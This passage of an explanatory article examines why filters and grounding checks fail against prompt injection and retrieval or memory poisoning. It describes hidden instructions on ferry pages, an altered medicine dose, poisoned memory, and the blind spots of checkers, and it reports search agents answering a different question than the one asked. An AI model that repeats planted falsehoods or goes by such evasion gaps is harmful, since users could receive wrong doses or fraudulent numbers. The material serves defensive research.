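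Chen and colleagues met this problem in practice when they collected their pages. They started with about 603,000 pages that a deployed classifier had flagged and added a sample of pages that matched certain phrases. Removing duplicates left 1,092,957 pages. Three language models then voted on each page, and only 58,036 (5.3%) received enough votes to count as real injections. Even if the classifier had flagged all of those, only about a tenth of its flags would have been right. Someone collecting examples may deliberately use a broad filter, so this figure doesn't measure how often users saw false alarms.

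### False doses and stock tips

An output filter can extract a link, look up its address and remove it without determining whether the surrounding sentences are true. It can also check for private data if it has a list of what to protect. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a filter that compared each answer with a fixed list of secrets allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks, while every other defense eventually failed. The filter only had to look for the listed strings, regardless of how the attacker persuaded the model.

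Nobody can write a similar list of false statements. "Take two tablets every four hours" may be correct for one medicine and dangerous for another, and a wrong dose may differ from the right one by a single digit. To check the instruction, a filter would need the name of the medicine, the tablet strength, and often the patient's age and other conditions. It would also need a reliable reference, such as the official drug label. A filter could instead flag every dose, but most of its warnings would then appear on correct answers.

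A stock tip is even harder to check. The filter could compare a claimed price rise with market data, but no data can confirm a prediction that the share is about to soar. Reference sources can also lack real news about a company when it first appears, so blocking every unconfirmed claim would block some true ones.

*Utility Under Attack* (2026) tests defenses by poisoning an assistant's memory with false statements that contain no instructions. For each of 120 questions, a model wrote a plausible false answer and three short exchanges that asserted it in the tone of an ordinary chat. A detector that looks for commands or attempts to steal data has nothing to find in this text.

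### Checking answers against requests and sources

Consistency checks can work without a list of bad content. One kind compares the answer with the user's request. Microsoft recommends monitoring an assistant's steps for departures from the intended task, which it calls plan drift detection, and using "critic agents" to audit inputs and outputs. Comparing the answer with the request could catch the false security alert in ChatGPT's page summary, because a user who asks for a summary of a software project hasn't asked about a new device on their account.

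A false dose passes this check if the user asked about the dose. Microsoft's researchers also developed TaskTracker, which looks for signs of injection in the model's internal activity instead of its text. It detects changes to the task, so it too would probably miss a false answer to the user's question.

Another kind of filter, a grounding check, tests whether the source supports the answer. A product can use a model trained for natural language inference, which judges whether one text follows from another. On the ferry page with the hidden instruction, the visible number ends in 20 but the answer gives a number ending in 77, so the answer fails. The checker has to receive only the visible text, or the hidden instruction might appear to support the false number. A grounding check could also have caught the altered dose in the HashJack tests, if the genuine page stated the correct dose.

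The same check approves the lie on the other ferry page. That page states that the number ends in 77, and the assistant repeats it faithfully. The reasoning behind a grounding check has two conditions:

the source supports the answer + the source is true → the answer is true

The checker tests only whether the source supports the answer. If an attacker has put a false number in the source, an answer that repeats it passes the check and an answer that gives the right number fails.

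Such a checker's confidence can be misleading, as an experiment on building regulations shows. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) describes a system that answers questions from a collection of documents, some of them poisoned. Poisoning reduced the share of strictly correct answers by 21.6 percentage points but the share of strongly asserted answers by only 4.3 points, so the tone would have given readers little warning.

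When a natural language inference model approved an answer, the answer was correct 81.4% of the time. The model was more confident in a correct answer than in a wrong one 58% of the time with a defense on the system's document search and 21% without it, where guessing would give 50%. Among approved answers that cited no planted passage, the figure was 81%, so the model's confidence was useful mainly when the sources were clean. In a separate test, self-ratings were also unreliable for poisoned answers. Only 11.9% of the 134 poisoned answers with a rating of 5 were strictly correct.

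A checker can also miss an error when the source is accurate. Suppose a page correctly gives the adult dose of a medicine, and a parent asks for a child's dose. The assistant may report the adult dose, and a checker that looks only for the number on the page will approve it. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) found this kind of error in AI search agents, which gave users the answer to a similar question instead of the one they asked. Prompting the agents to check the conditions in the question made the error less common but didn't eliminate it.

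A second source can expose a false number only if the attacker doesn't control that source and the product detects the disagreement. In the experiment on building regulations, only 9.4% of the correct answers under poisoning explicitly mentioned the conflict between sources. Sources may not conflict if the same fraudster wrote them, as with the false airline numbers planted across several sites.
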